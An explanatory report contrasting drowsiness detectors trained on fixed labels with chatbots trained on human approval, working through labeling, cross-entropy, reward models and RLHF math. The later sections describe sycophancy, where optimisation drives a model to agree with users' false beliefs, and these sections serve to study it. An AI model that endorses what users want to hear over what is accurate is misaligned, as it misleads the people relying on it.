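# Driver-State Classifiers Trained on Fixed Labels and AI Models Trained on Human Approval: Where the Safety Difference Comes From

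## Two kinds of learned system that estimate a person's state

A driver monitoring system uses in-car sensors and software to estimate whether the driver is drowsy or distracted, and warns when the estimate crosses a threshold. A chatbot is a program that replies to messages in ordinary language. Engineers usually build both by machine learning, which means they fit the software to data instead of writing all its rules by hand. Both also estimate a person's state, the monitoring system from a face or a steering wheel and the chatbot from a conversation.

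AI safety researchers nonetheless worry far more about chatbots than about drowsiness alarms, and it is not obvious what they should worry about. It might be learning itself, or the fact that developers train chatbots partly on whether people approve of the replies but train an alarm to match a record of who was actually drowsy. It might also be some other difference between a small program with one job and a large one with many.

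### A camera and a chatbot

Tesla's drowsiness warning is a typical example of the first kind. When it was introduced, Morris (2023) reported in *Fortune* that the cabin camera detects signs such as yawns and rapid blinks, which the software combines with an analysis of how the person is driving. According to the owner's manual page, Tesla's *Driver Drowsiness Warning*, the feature comes on above 65 km/h, after at least ten minutes of driving, and only while the car is not driving itself. It only outputs a message on the instrument panel and a sound.

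A driver reading a text message may be distracted but wide awake, and EU law treats distraction and drowsiness separately. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) covers drowsiness. A system can meet it without a camera, by analysing steering corrections and drift within the lane, and must warn the driver no later than level 8 on a nine-point sleepiness scale. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) covers where the driver is looking. The car must warn the driver once their gaze has stayed well below the road for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for 6 seconds at 20 km/h or more. The driver can switch this warning off.

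Since 7 July 2026 all new cars and vans in the EU must have this distraction warning, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* of 13 July 2023 lets manufacturers choose the technology, but in practice buyers get a camera. Service-Public's *New cars* (2026), on the French government's information site, describes the device simply as a camera behind the steering wheel. WardsAuto put EU car sales at roughly 9 million in the first ten months of 2025, so at that pace the rule adds more than ten million monitored drivers' seats a year. Other countries may follow, since in March 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted a regulation modelled on the EU one, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

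Chatbots are more common still. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) gives ChatGPT alone more than 1 billion weekly active users.

A chatbot's estimate of its user is harder to see than a warning light. Sometimes it shows in the wording. Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, give "It sounds like you have a great plan already" as an example of an assistant attributing a state of mind to the person it is talking to. But an assistant can produce a stock phrase like that without estimating anything, so researchers have looked inside the models. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, showed that they could predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal activity of an open chatbot model, and called what they had found a "user model".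 *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reanalysed the same task and found that a classifier given only the words of the conversation predicts the four attributes almost as well. The information was already in the text, and reading it from the network does not establish that the network uses it, so the inference to a "user model" was premature.

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, went further by testing whether changing the estimate changes the replies. They had three open models of seven to eight billion parameters answer multiple-choice questions about the person in a conversation. They then learned to compress each model's internal state into 128 numbers, chosen so that a second copy of the model, which never saw the conversation, would give the same answers when it received them. Editing the numbers amounts to editing the estimate. In Llama-3.1-8B,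 one of the three, an edit toward a chosen answer (from "male" to "female", say) flipped the answers about the user 78% of the time, against 13% for a random edit of the same size. An edit from middle to low income moved travel recommendations toward cheaper options, and an edit to the user's apparent intent changed whether the model refused the same harmful request. The edits also flipped attributes that the researchers had not meant to change 37% of the time on average. Still, it seems safe to say that these fairly small models contain an estimate of the user and that their replies depend on it.

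### The vocabulary of training

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes an input, such as an image or a conversation, and produces an output. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs are good by some measure, and most of this report's argument depends on the choice of measure.

In supervised learning, a model is scored on how well its outputs match known answers, called labels. Ajayi, Kurien and colleagues (2026) used this method to detect drowsiness in *A Subject-Independent Temporal Framework for Behavioural Eye-Based Driver Drowsiness Detection*. They had 65,929 face images from four drivers. Software located points around the eyes in each image and calculated how open the eyes were. Each training example consisted of such measurements from 10, 20 or 30 consecutive images, with a label of drowsy or not drowsy. The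 researchers trained on three drivers and tested on the fourth, then rotated the drivers so that every test used a face new to the model.

The loss measures the gap between the model's output and the label. For a yes-or-no label, a common choice is −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. If the driver was drowsy, the loss is about 0.1 when the model gave drowsiness a 90% chance and about 2.3 when it gave 10%. Training goes through the examples repeatedly, adjusting the parameters slightly each time to lower the average loss.

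A fixed external label is one that people or instruments produce without reference to the model's output, so nothing the model outputs can change it. For example, in *Assessment of the Potential of Wrist-Worn Wearable Sensors for Driver Drowsiness Detection*, Kundinger, Sofra and Riener (2020) had an observer score video clips of each driver's face after the drive, and the classifier's later output did not affect those scores.

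Reinforcement learning trains a model with scores rather than correct answers. The model is now a policy, a rule for choosing an output for each input, and each output it tries receives a score called a reward. Training makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. It aims to maximise the expected value of *r*(*x*, *a*), where *x* is the input, *a* is the output the policy chose, and *r* is the reward. Because the reward depends on *a*, training only provides scores for outputs the policy tries. If one of those outputs gets an undeservedly high score, the policy will produce it more often.

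Developers train chatbots with both methods. They start with supervised learning on a huge body of existing text, where the label is the next word (or piece of a word). The loss is still −log(*p*), but there are many thousands of possible answers instead of two. Reinforcement learning comes later, and part of the reward has traditionally come from people's judgements of the model's replies, usually through a second model that predicts those judgements. Favourable and unfavourable judgements of a model's own outputs make up an approval signal.

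Fixed labels and human approval differ in whether the score for an output depends on how somebody reacted to it. Either signal can be used with supervised learning or reinforcement learning. An engineer could train a drowsiness detector by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 whenever its output matched the observer's rating, and the ratings would still be fixed. A developer could also use approval in supervised learning, by collecting the replies that users liked best and training a chatbot on them as labels.

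### Two explanations and what each predicts

According to the learning explanation, a chatbot poses added risk because it is machine-learned. There is a serious case for this, because nobody writes down the rule that a trained model follows. The rule is whatever the parameters encode after many small adjustments, and a model that fits its training examples well can still behave oddly on inputs unlike them. But this is equally true of an eye-closure classifier, so the explanation can account for a difference in risk between the two systems only if the chatbot carries more of the same hazard.

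According to the approval explanation, the added risk comes from a training signal that rewards pleasing the person being modelled. The signal does no damage when the pleasing answer is also true or useful, as it often is. When the pleasing answer differs from the true or useful one, training favours the pleasing one. The expected fault is therefore sycophancy, which means endorsing what a person believes or wants to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement.

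The explanations lead to different predictions about what would happen if the two systems exchanged training signals. Suppose a carmaker keeps the same camera, network and roads but replaces the labels with drivers' ratings of each alert, collected through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on the steering wheel. Under the learning explanation, the risk would not change much, because the monitor is a learned system either way. Under the approval explanation, the monitor's errors would shift toward missed warnings.

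An example with invented numbers shows how this would happen and when it would not. Let a thumbs up count as +1, a thumbs down as −1 and silence as 0. Suppose drivers approve of 40% of correct alerts, since few people like being told that they are nodding off, and 10% of false ones. A correct alert then scores −0.2 on average and a false alert −0.8. Silence scores higher than either, so the best policy by this measure is never to warn anyone. If drivers instead approve of 70% of correct alerts, a correct alert scores +0.4, and warning scores better than silence whenever the chance that the driver is drowsy exceeds two thirds. A monitor trained this way would warn sparingly but still work. So the approval explanation does not predict disaster every time approval is used in training. Its prediction depends on how far people's approval departs from accuracy, which has to be measured.

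The opposite exchange takes a chatbot and removes every stage of training that uses people's reactions to its replies, leaving only answers that somebody wrote or checked without seeing what the model had said. If the learning explanation is right, the risk stays about where it was. If the approval explanation is right, most of the added risk disappears. The chatbot would still make mistakes, but they would no longer lean toward what the user hoped to hear, or would do so only as far as the training text does. (People flatter each other in writing too, and a model that imitates text will pick up some of that.)

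The results could also show that each explanation accounts for part of the gap. Even if a chatbot trained on fixed labels stayed just as risky, that would not show that learning itself is the cause, because other properties of chatbots could be responsible.

### Other differences between the two systems

A comparison between a real driver monitor and a real chatbot changes at least four things besides the training signal.

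The two kinds of system differ in the range of outputs they can produce. The *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) from Euro NCAP, which issues safety ratings for European cars, gives points for detecting eight driver states: long distraction, short repeated distraction, phone use, drowsiness, impairment from causes such as alcohol, microsleep, sleep and unresponsiveness. Withholding an alert is almost the only way a system that chooses from such a list can please anyone. A chatbot can produce any text, including praise, reassurance and a persuasive case for what the user already thinks. If a driver monitor trained on approval turned out to be harmless, that might be because its limited outputs gave it few ways to do harm.

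The two kinds of system differ just as much in general ability. The classifiers that Ajayi and colleagues trained can only estimate a driver's state from a few eye measurements, while a chatbot can summarise a contract, write software and give advice on a quarrel. Working out what a particular person would like to hear is difficult, so a weak model trained on approval might never learn which flattery wins it. Ability could also be dangerous regardless of the training signal, in which case neither explanation would be quite correct.

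Both kinds of system can act, but they differ in who chooses the action. Engineers decide in advance what a car does when its monitor detects that the driver is asleep. For a drowsy driver, Euro NCAP gives a car half a point for a warning and one and a half points for an intervention, such as making the other safety systems react earlier. The protocol also describes an emergency function that can bring the car to a safe stop when the driver no longer responds. Chatbots have turned into agents that put together their own sequence of steps. CTV News describes these agents as performing tasks on demand, evaluating the results and making improvements autonomously.

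Finally, the two systems differ greatly in what information they have about people. The EU's distraction rule forbids the monitor from identifying the driver and lets it keep only the data it needs to function. Holmov and colleagues tested for thirteen attributes of a chatbot's user, including gender, education and trust in AI. If a monitor cannot tell drivers apart, approval from the steering-wheel buttons can teach it only how much warning drivers tolerate on average. If it could remember individual drivers, the same signal could teach it to stop warning the drivers who resent it, however tired they are.

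## What a fixed label is, and how a drowsiness detector learns from one

Whether a label is fixed and external depends on both who or what produced it and whether the model's output could have changed it. An observer who scores a video of a driver's face is giving an opinion, but the opinion is about the driver, and the observer forms it without seeing any detector's output for the same video. An eye tracker involves no opinion, but if the detector's alarm sounds during the recording and the driver's eyes snap open, the detector has changed the measurement that should serve as its label. Engineers can avoid this by recording the drives before the detector exists or by switching off its warnings.

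### Where the labels come from

PERCLOS is the percentage of time, over a set window, that the eyelids cover most of the pupil:

PERCLOS = 100 × (time with the eye at least 80% closed) / (length of the window)

Daza, Bergasa and colleagues (2014), in *Fusion of Optimized Indicators from Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, used a 30-second window and left out ordinary blinks. One-minute windows are also common. The measure came out of driving-simulator studies. Dinges, Mallis and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluation of techniques for ocular measurement as an index of fatigue*, then checked it in a sleep-deprivation experiment against the psychomotor vigilance test, in which people press a button as soon as a signal appears and slow responses count as lapses of attention. A camera and a formula produce the number without human judgement, but it describes only the eyelids. In *Detection of Drowsiness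 and Impending Microsleep from Eye Movements*, Makowski, Prasse and colleagues (2023) point out that tired people can hold their eyes open even while their brain activity shows signs of sleep.

Drivers label their own sleepiness on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS), which Torbjörn Åkerstedt and Mats Gillberg published in 1990. The scale runs from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). Level 7 means sleepy but making no effort to stay awake, and level 8 means making some effort. *Challenges of Driver Drowsiness Prediction* (Perkins, Sitaula and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 126 studies and found that the KSS was the most popular label. Researchers convert the ratings to a yes-or-no label in different ways. Makowski and colleagues counted level 7 as drowsy, while Daza and colleagues say researchers normally discard it, so the same five minutes of driving can be labeled drowsy in one dataset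 and left out of another.

Drivers can also misreport their sleepiness. *Video-based observer rated sleepiness versus self-reported subjective sleepiness in real road driving* (Ahlstrom, Fors and colleagues, 2015) drew on a road experiment in which one driver admitted to answering 8 when the truth was 9, because she feared that the experimenters would stop the drive. Her label was wrong, but it was still fixed, because no detector's output had influenced her. If an alarm has sounded shortly before the question, the detector's output may have influenced the answer, which makes the driver's own rating a borderline case.

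Observer ratings come from someone who watches the driver live or on video. Wierwille and Ellsworth introduced a five-level scale for drivers in 1994. Ahlstrom and colleagues used three levels: 0 for alert, 1 for sleepy without effort to stay awake, and 2 for very sleepy. Signs of level 1 include occasional long blinks, some yawning and eye rubbing, while signs of level 2 include half-closed eyes, an empty gaze and a nodding head. An alarm might influence an observer riding in the car, but it cannot influence one who scores stored video unless the recording includes it.

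Labels can be based on brain activity recorded through electrodes on the scalp, a technique called electroencephalography (EEG). In *Comparison of Lightweight Methods for Vehicle Dynamics-Based Driver Drowsiness Detection*, Nakagama, Ishii and Yoshizoe (2025) computed (θ + α)/β, where θ, α and β are the strength of the signal at 4–8, 8–13 and 13–20 cycles per second. A high value means that slow waves dominate. They labelled the lowest 60% of values awake and the highest 22.2% drowsy. Because those cut-offs are shares of the recordings, the method labels some driving drowsy in any dataset, even one in which everyone was wide awake. EEG works best once a person is clearly asleep. According to Makowski and colleagues, it does not identify the drowsy transition unambiguously across people, and the muscle movements of driving contaminate the signal.

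Distraction detectors need a label for where the driver is looking. An annotator can assign each video frame to a zone, such as the road, a mirror or the driver's lap. The European Commission's distraction rule defines its zones by geometry. The warning zone lies below a plane sloping 30 degrees downward from the driver's eyes, and by default excludes the windscreen, the windows and a margin around them. In the approval test, a driver looks at chosen points such as a knee, the gear shifter and the infotainment display, so the testers know the right answer in advance. Gaze is easier to verify than sleepiness, though a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else. Legislators set the limits of 3.5 and 6 seconds used to turn a gaze estimate into a warning, so no network has to learn them.

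### PERCLOS as rule, input and label

Drowsiness systems use PERCLOS in three ways, and what a system has learned depends on which one it uses. In the simplest, an engineer sets a threshold by hand, and the system gives a warning when PERCLOS exceeds it. The software may have learned to find the eyes, but it hasn't learned what sleepiness looks like.

Daza and colleagues also used PERCLOS as an input. Their neural network received it together with measures of steering and lane position, and learned to output "alert" or "drowsy". PERCLOS alone scored 0.86 on the average of two rates, the share of drowsy periods detected and the share of alert periods correctly identified. Measures of driving scored between 0.37 and 0.75. The comparison probably overstates the advantage of PERCLOS, because the labels were KSS ratings that three experts had reviewed while looking at the camera system's measurements,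 so the labels already reflected some of the input.

PERCLOS can itself be the label. Nakagama and colleagues list a detector for commercial vehicles that worked from steering and took its labels partly from PERCLOS. Such a system has to learn how steering relates to eyelid closure. If an engineer instead trains a network to reproduce PERCLOS from video of the face, the best possible network measures eyelid closure perfectly and does nothing else. A drowsy driver who forces her eyes open gets a low score, and that score is correct according to the label.

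The same caution applies to reported accuracy. *Improving Driver Drowsiness Detection via Personalized EAR/MAR Thresholds and CNN-Based Classification* (Ersoy, Tatar and colleagues, 2026) reports 99.1% accuracy for eye state and 98.8% for yawning. Those are good results for recognising eye state and yawns, but they don't measure how often a person showing those signs is dangerously sleepy.

### From recordings to a warning

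*Multi-Timescale Drowsiness Characterization Based on a Video of a Driver's Face* (Massoz, Verly and Van Droogenbroeck, 2018) describes every stage of training a detector. The researchers recorded 35 young, healthy people who went without sleep for up to 30 hours, and used data from 29 of them. Each person took three ten-minute reaction tests while an infrared camera filmed their face: one on the first morning, one before dawn on the second day and one around noon that day. The participants were watching a screen in a laboratory, whereas a carmaker would want recordings of people driving.

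The labels came from the button presses. The researchers adjusted reaction times for how fast each person had been when rested, then averaged them over windows of different lengths. An average of 400 milliseconds or less gave the label 0, for alert, and an average of 500 milliseconds or more gave the label 1, for drowsy. Anything between gave 0.5.

The system has two networks trained on different labels. The first measures the distance between the eyelids and was trained on images in which people had marked points on the lids by hand. Its typical error was about half a pixel. The second takes a minute of these distances, 1,800 for each eye, and outputs the probability that the person is drowsy. It was trained on the reaction times, so it could have learned more than eyelid position, such as a pattern of slow blinks that tends to accompany slow reactions.

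Training then minimises the cross-entropy, which for yes-or-no labels is the average of the −log loss introduced earlier:

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ [ *y*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ + (1 − *y*ᵢ) ln(1 − *p*ᵢ) ]

Here *N* is the number of windows, *y*ᵢ is the label of window *i*, and *p*ᵢ is the probability of drowsiness the model gave it. Only the first term remains when the label is 1, and only the second when it is 0. Massoz and colleagues used a version that differs from this one by an amount that depends only on the labels, so the same outputs minimise both.

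A network typically computes *p* from a raw score *z*, with *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). The slope of one window's loss with respect to *z* is *p* − *y*. If the model gives a probability of 0.3 to a window labeled "drowsy", the slope is −0.7 and training pushes the score up. If it gives 0.3 to a window labeled "alert", the slope is +0.3 and training pushes the score down, but less strongly. For a group of windows that the model cannot tell apart, the pushes cancel when *p* equals the share of them labeled "drowsy". The model therefore learns to reproduce the frequencies in its labels, whatever caused them.

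Testing has to use people who are new to the model, since a network can learn how a particular person looks when tired. Massoz and colleagues trained 29 versions of the drowsiness network, each using 23 people for training, 5 others for choosing settings, and 1 more for testing. With a full minute of video, the versions together detected 74% of drowsy moments and correctly identified 95% of alert ones, for an overall accuracy of 94%. At the shortest timescale, five seconds, the accuracy was 71%.

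A detector that never warned anyone would have scored 97% on the one-minute test, beating the trained system's 94%, because the test had 5,345 alert moments and only 155 drowsy ones. The trained system caught about 115 of the drowsy moments and raised about 278 false alarms, so roughly seven in ten of its alarms were wrong. It is still far more useful than a detector that never warns, but accuracy is a poor measure of that when drowsiness is rare, as it is on real roads.

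Finally, the trained detector estimates the probability *p* that the driver is drowsy, and engineers have to choose how high *p* must be before the car warns. They decide how bad a false alarm is (*F*) and how bad it is to miss a drowsy driver (*M*). Warning is worthwhile when *p* exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*), so someone who considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm should set the threshold at 0.1. Lowering the threshold catches more drowsy drivers but annoys more alert ones.

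Detectors are often compared by their AUC, the chance that a random drowsy window gets a higher score than a random alert one, which doesn't depend on a fixed threshold. Guessing gives 0.5. Makowski and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 47 people and tested their networks on people absent from the training data. The best AUC was 0.70 when the label was a KSS rating of 7 or more, and 0.95 when it was a microsleep in the next ten seconds. They conclude that microsleep is the less noisy label. They may be right, since their networks trained on microsleeps predicted KSS ratings at least as well as those trained on the ratings themselves. But they defined a microsleep as an eye closure of at least one second, and eye closure was also among the inputs, which ought to make microsleeps easier to predict than how a person feels. When the preceding minute contained no microsleep, the best AUC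 for microsleeps fell to 0.87.

### What EU law requires

The European Commission's Regulation 2021/1341 requires a drowsiness warning at KSS level 8 and permits one at level 7. The manufacturer tests the system on at least ten people who had no part in developing it, and submits the evidence. Participants learn the scale, drive on a road or in a simulator, and rate themselves about every five minutes once they begin to feel sleepy. A warning counts as a hit if the rating before or after it is at least 7. A rise to 8 or 9 without a warning normally counts as a miss, with exceptions for ratings that fall back straight away.

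Sensitivity is the number of hits divided by hits plus misses. The system passes if average sensitivity across participants is above 40%, or if the lower end of a 90% confidence interval is above 20%. On an open road, these limits drop to 35% and 17.5%. A system can therefore be legal and still miss more than half of the episodes it is meant to detect. The regulation requires makers to avoid or minimise errors, but the acceptance criteria set no numerical limit on false alarms, so a system that warned constantly would score 100% on sensitivity.

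The test procedure recommends that manufacturers mute the warning so that it does not change the participant's state before the next rating. The label then stays fixed because the system's output cannot affect it. If the sound were on, a correct warning could wake the driver and lower the next rating, so that the warning looked like a false alarm.

Manufacturers may use another measure if they show which value corresponds to KSS level 8. They may use EEG, PERCLOS, or ratings from at least three sleep experts who watch video without conferring. The experts must first show that their scores for a training video are close enough to its accepted ratings.

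### When the labels contain a mistake

Ahlstrom and colleagues asked 40 untrained people to rate 54 one-minute clips of drivers on a Swedish motorway. The clips showed 20 drivers, who had driven both when alert and when short of sleep and had rated themselves on the KSS as they drove. The researchers grouped those self-ratings into three levels to match the observers' scale. Before starting, the observers practised on ten clips and saw the driver's own rating after each.

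The observers matched the drivers 41% of the time, compared with 33% for picking levels at random. They also agreed little with one another. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.15. Observers who felt sure were hardly more likely to be right.

The researchers had chosen the clips so that each level of self-rated sleepiness was equally common by day and by night. The observers' ratings were not balanced in the same way:

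| Clips | Alert | Sleepy, no effort to stay awake | Very sleepy | All ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 419 | 373 | 288 | 1,080 |
| Night | 312 | 488 | 279 | 1,079 |

Observers put 61% of their daytime ratings and 71% of their night-time ratings in one of the two sleepy categories. By the drivers' own account, the figure was 67% for both. Suppose an engineer trains a detector on the observers' ratings, counting either sleepy level as "drowsy". Cross-entropy is lowest when the output matches the frequency of the label, so if lighting were the detector's only input, it would learn to output 0.61 by day and 0.71 by night. Darkness is also visible in footage of the driver's face, so training would still push a detector that used the face to treat darkness as a sign of drowsiness, unless the facial cues accounted for the difference.

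At night, the observers chose "alert" less often and the middle category more often, but their use of "very sleepy" barely changed (27% by day and 26% by night). A car that warns only at the top level would therefore hardly be affected, while one that warns at the first signs of sleepiness would warn alert night drivers more often and sleepy daytime drivers less often. Testing on further ratings from the same observers would not expose the fault, because the test labels would share it. It might not show up on the road either, since people driving at night are sleepier on average and the shortcut would often give the right answer.

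Poor video may have made the task harder, so the researchers tried again with better video and ten human-factors specialists from their own institute. Each specialist saw four pairs of clips, with the same driver alert in one and very sleepy in the other, and had only to pick the sleepy one. They were right 35% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. All ten picked the wrong clip in two of the four pairs, including one where the driver had a microsleep a few minutes after the sleepy clip and nearly hit the barrier. The specialists said that boredom and sleepiness were hard to tell apart.

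Four pairs are too few to say that experts do worse than chance, and the drivers' own ratings can also be wrong. By contrast, the Virginia Tech report *Drowsiness Metrics and Thresholds* gives higher overall hit rates for observer ratings and PERCLOS than for drivers' own KSS ratings, which had hit rates of only 64% to 74% and false alarm rates of 22% to 32%. So it is not settled which label is best, but it seems clear that reasonable labels disagree a good deal and that a detector will inherit the faults of the one researchers choose.

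### New drivers and new datasets

Even a good label covers only the people and conditions in the recordings. In *Real-Time Drivers' Drowsiness Detection and Analysis through Deep Learning* (2025), a network reached 99.6% test accuracy on the public NTHU-DDD dataset. In *UL-DD*, Bodaghi, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) note that the 36 people in that dataset were pretending to be drowsy. A network can do very well on it by recognising how people act tired, which may look quite different from how people look when they are tired and trying not to admit it to themselves. Bodaghi and colleagues built their own dataset from 19 people in 40-minute simulator sessions, with a KSS rating every four minutes, partly to capture the gradual change that acted scenes leave out.

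Some of the high scores in this field come from testing a model on the data it learned from. Nakagama and colleagues rebuilt a steering-based detector with a published accuracy of 98%. When they trained and tested it on the same recordings, they got 97%. When they held back a tenth of the data for testing, accuracy fell to 65% and the AUC to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They used a different dataset and different labels from the original, so this does not prove that the published figure was wrong, but it shows how much testing on the training data can inflate accuracy. Their own simpler method reached 88% on held-back data. They don't describe keeping drivers separate between training and testing for either method, so both might do worse on a new driver.

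Differences between people make drowsiness harder to detect with every kind of sensor. Ersoy and colleagues gained 2% to 3% in accuracy by setting the eye and mouth thresholds for each driver before the drive, because relaxed eyes are more open in some people than in others. *Calibration-Free EEG-based Driver Drowsiness Detection with Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes variation in brain activity between drivers as a considerable challenge for detectors meant to work on new people.

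The signs of drowsiness also depend on its cause. *Towards Generalizable Drowsiness Monitoring with Physiological Sensors* (Wang, Ayas and colleagues, 2025) compared heart, breathing and skin measurements from four datasets. Faster breathing went with fatigue after physical exercise, but slower breathing went with drowsiness on a monotonous drive. A detector that had learned one pattern would take the other as a sign of alertness. The odds of a "drowsy" label were also about twelve times as high with objective labels, such as ratings of facial video, as with self-ratings. That number is hard to interpret, because each dataset combined one cause of drowsiness with one kind of label, and the exercise study did not involve driving. A few signs, including a steadier heart rhythm and shallower breathing, held across the combined data, so more varied recordings may partly solve the problem of transfer.

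### Which way the errors lean

These errors can kill people. A detector may miss drowsiness in a driver who fights to keep her eyes open, or fail on a face unlike those in its training data. It may also give so many false alarms at night that the driver mutes it, which the EU's drowsiness rule lets drivers do. The system can make all of these errors without having learned anything about what drivers want.

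In the slope *p* − *y*, a missed warning counts the same whether the driver would have been grateful for the warning or furious. Some errors will suit the driver, as silence often does, but training cannot favour those errors because the driver's reaction is not in the loss and no output can change the label. People can still account for drivers' wishes by hand, for example if a carmaker raises the warning threshold after complaints, but that is a deliberate decision they can reverse.

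Labels can also be biased towards what drivers would like. Suppose every driver in the training data understates their sleepiness by one level, as the woman on the road test did. A detector trained to warn at a reported 8 will then warn at a true 9, which is dangerously late. But training would keep the error from growing, because if the detector also failed to warn at a reported 8, its loss would go up and training would correct it. If the detector were trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on the steering wheel instead, nothing would correct that failure for as long as drivers preferred not to be warned.

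## How approval becomes a training signal, and what it has been shown to do

Training can reuse a drowsiness recording and its label thousands of times. Approval is harder to use because a thumbs up applies to one particular reply, and reinforcement learning keeps producing new replies that nobody has judged. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) therefore trains a second model, the reward model, to predict people's judgements, and uses those predictions in their place.

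### From comparisons to a reward model

Developers first use supervised learning to train a model to hold a conversation. They give it a prompt, meaning the conversation so far, and sample two or more answers. A rater picks the best one. Choosing between two answers is easier than scoring each out of ten, and raters who would give different scores can still agree on which answer is better.

The reward model has to turn these choices into a score *r*(*x*, *y*) for any answer *y* to any prompt *x*. Most developers use the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and ties the chance of winning a comparison to the difference between two scores:

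P(*y* beats *y*′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(*x*, *y*) − *r*(*x*, *y*′))))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Adding ten to every score doesn't change these chances, because the formula uses only the gaps.

Training lowers the average of −log P, where P is the probability that the formula gives to the rater's choice. The drowsiness detector is trained with the same loss, so the reward model also learns to reproduce the frequencies in its labels. If raters choose the answer that agrees with the user 73% of the time, the loss is lowest when that answer scores 1 point higher than the other.

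So far the process is similar to training a detector, because the raters chose without seeing the reward model's scores, which makes their choices fixed external labels. But these labels record which answer a rater preferred, rather than an observed state such as how sleepy a driver looked. If raters prefer flattery, a reward model that scores it highly may be predicting their choices perfectly.

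### Maximising the reward

In the last step, developers train the chatbot itself, now the policy, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. They also penalise it for drifting away from the starting model. The objective is to maximise

E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy being trained, π₀ is the starting model, and the first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π(*y*|*x*)/π₀(*y*|*x*)) over those answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they diverge. The penalty is there because the reward model has only learned from answers that resemble the starting model's, and its scores for very different text may be meaningless. A larger β makes the penalty weaker and the optimisation stronger. (Many papers use β for the weight of the penalty itself, which reverses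 its meaning.)

This problem has an exact solution:

π(*y*|*x*) = π₀(*y*|*x*) e^(β*r*(*x*, *y*)) / *Z*(*x*)

The best policy, π\*, multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(β*r*), and *Z* rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Written in terms of π\*, the objective is (1/β) ln *Z* − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term does not depend on the policy π, and the second is largest when π equals π\*, so π\* maximizes the objective. Real training only approximates π\* because computing power is limited and the network cannot represent every policy.

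Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees with it 30% of the time and corrects it 70%. Raters prefer the agreeing answer 73% of the time, so it scores 1 and the correction scores 0. At β = 1, training multiplies the weight of agreement by e, or about 2.72. The weights become 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82 for agreeing and 0.7 for correcting, so the model agrees 0.82/1.52, or about 54%, of the time. At β = 2, it agrees about 76% of the time. If raters instead prefer the correction 73% of the time, the scores swap, and agreement falls to about 14% at β = 1.

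| How often raters prefer the agreeing answer | Reward gap | Agreement at β = 1 | at β = 2 | at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | −1 | 14% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 55% | 0.2 | 34% | 39% | 54% |
| 73% | 1 | 54% | 76% | 98% |

When β is 1, the penalty stops agreement from rising above 54%. A model that stayed at 30% would have an average reward of 0.30 and no penalty. At 54%, the reward is 0.54 and the penalty is 0.12, for a total of 0.42. A model that always agreed would have a reward of 1 and a penalty of 1.20, for a total of −0.20, which is lower than if it had stayed at 30%.

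The bottom row of the table shows an effect that a drowsiness detector doesn't have. If 73% of the labels for some situation are "drowsy", the detector learns to output 0.73, but a policy whose raters prefer agreement 73% of the time can end up agreeing 98% of the time. This is because agreeing gets a higher reward every time, and only the penalty limits how often the policy does it. Even a slight preference can have a large effect if the optimisation is strong enough.

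Developers can also use a reward model without retraining the chatbot. In best-of-*N* selection, the starting model writes *N* answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. In the example, where agreeing answers always score higher, the user gets a correction only if all *N* answers are corrections. With four answers, the chance is 0.7⁴, or 24%, so the chatbot tells the user they are right 76% of the time, the same rate as at β = 2.

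### When optimisation increases agreement

The worked example assumes that every agreeing answer gets the same score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a result that holds for any scores. Let *A* be 1 when an answer agrees with the user and 0 when it does not. Then

change in agreement = Cov(*A*, e^(β*r*)) / *Z*

where the covariance is over the starting model's answers. It is positive if the agreeing answers have a higher average weight e^(β*r*) than the rest, and in that case training increases agreement. In the example it is 0.3 × 0.7 × (2.72 − 1) = 0.36, and dividing by *Z* = 1.52 gives 0.24, which is the rise from 30% to 54%.

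The factor, here 0.3 × 0.7, is close to zero when the starting model almost always gives the same kind of answer, so optimisation changes its answers little. If the model agreed with the false belief only 1% of the time, the same reward gap would raise agreement to about 3% at β = 1. A model that is confident of a fact is therefore fairly well protected against being trained to agree with a false belief about it, at least under mild optimisation.

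When β is small, whether agreement rises or falls depends only on whether agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections. Under stronger optimisation (larger β), this average does not always predict the result, because rare answers with very high scores can outweigh the rest. Suppose agreeing answers always score 1, while one correction in twenty scores 3 and the others score 0. If 30% of answers agree at first, agreement rises to 37% at β = 1 but falls to 13% at β = 2, where the high-scoring corrections outweigh all other answers.

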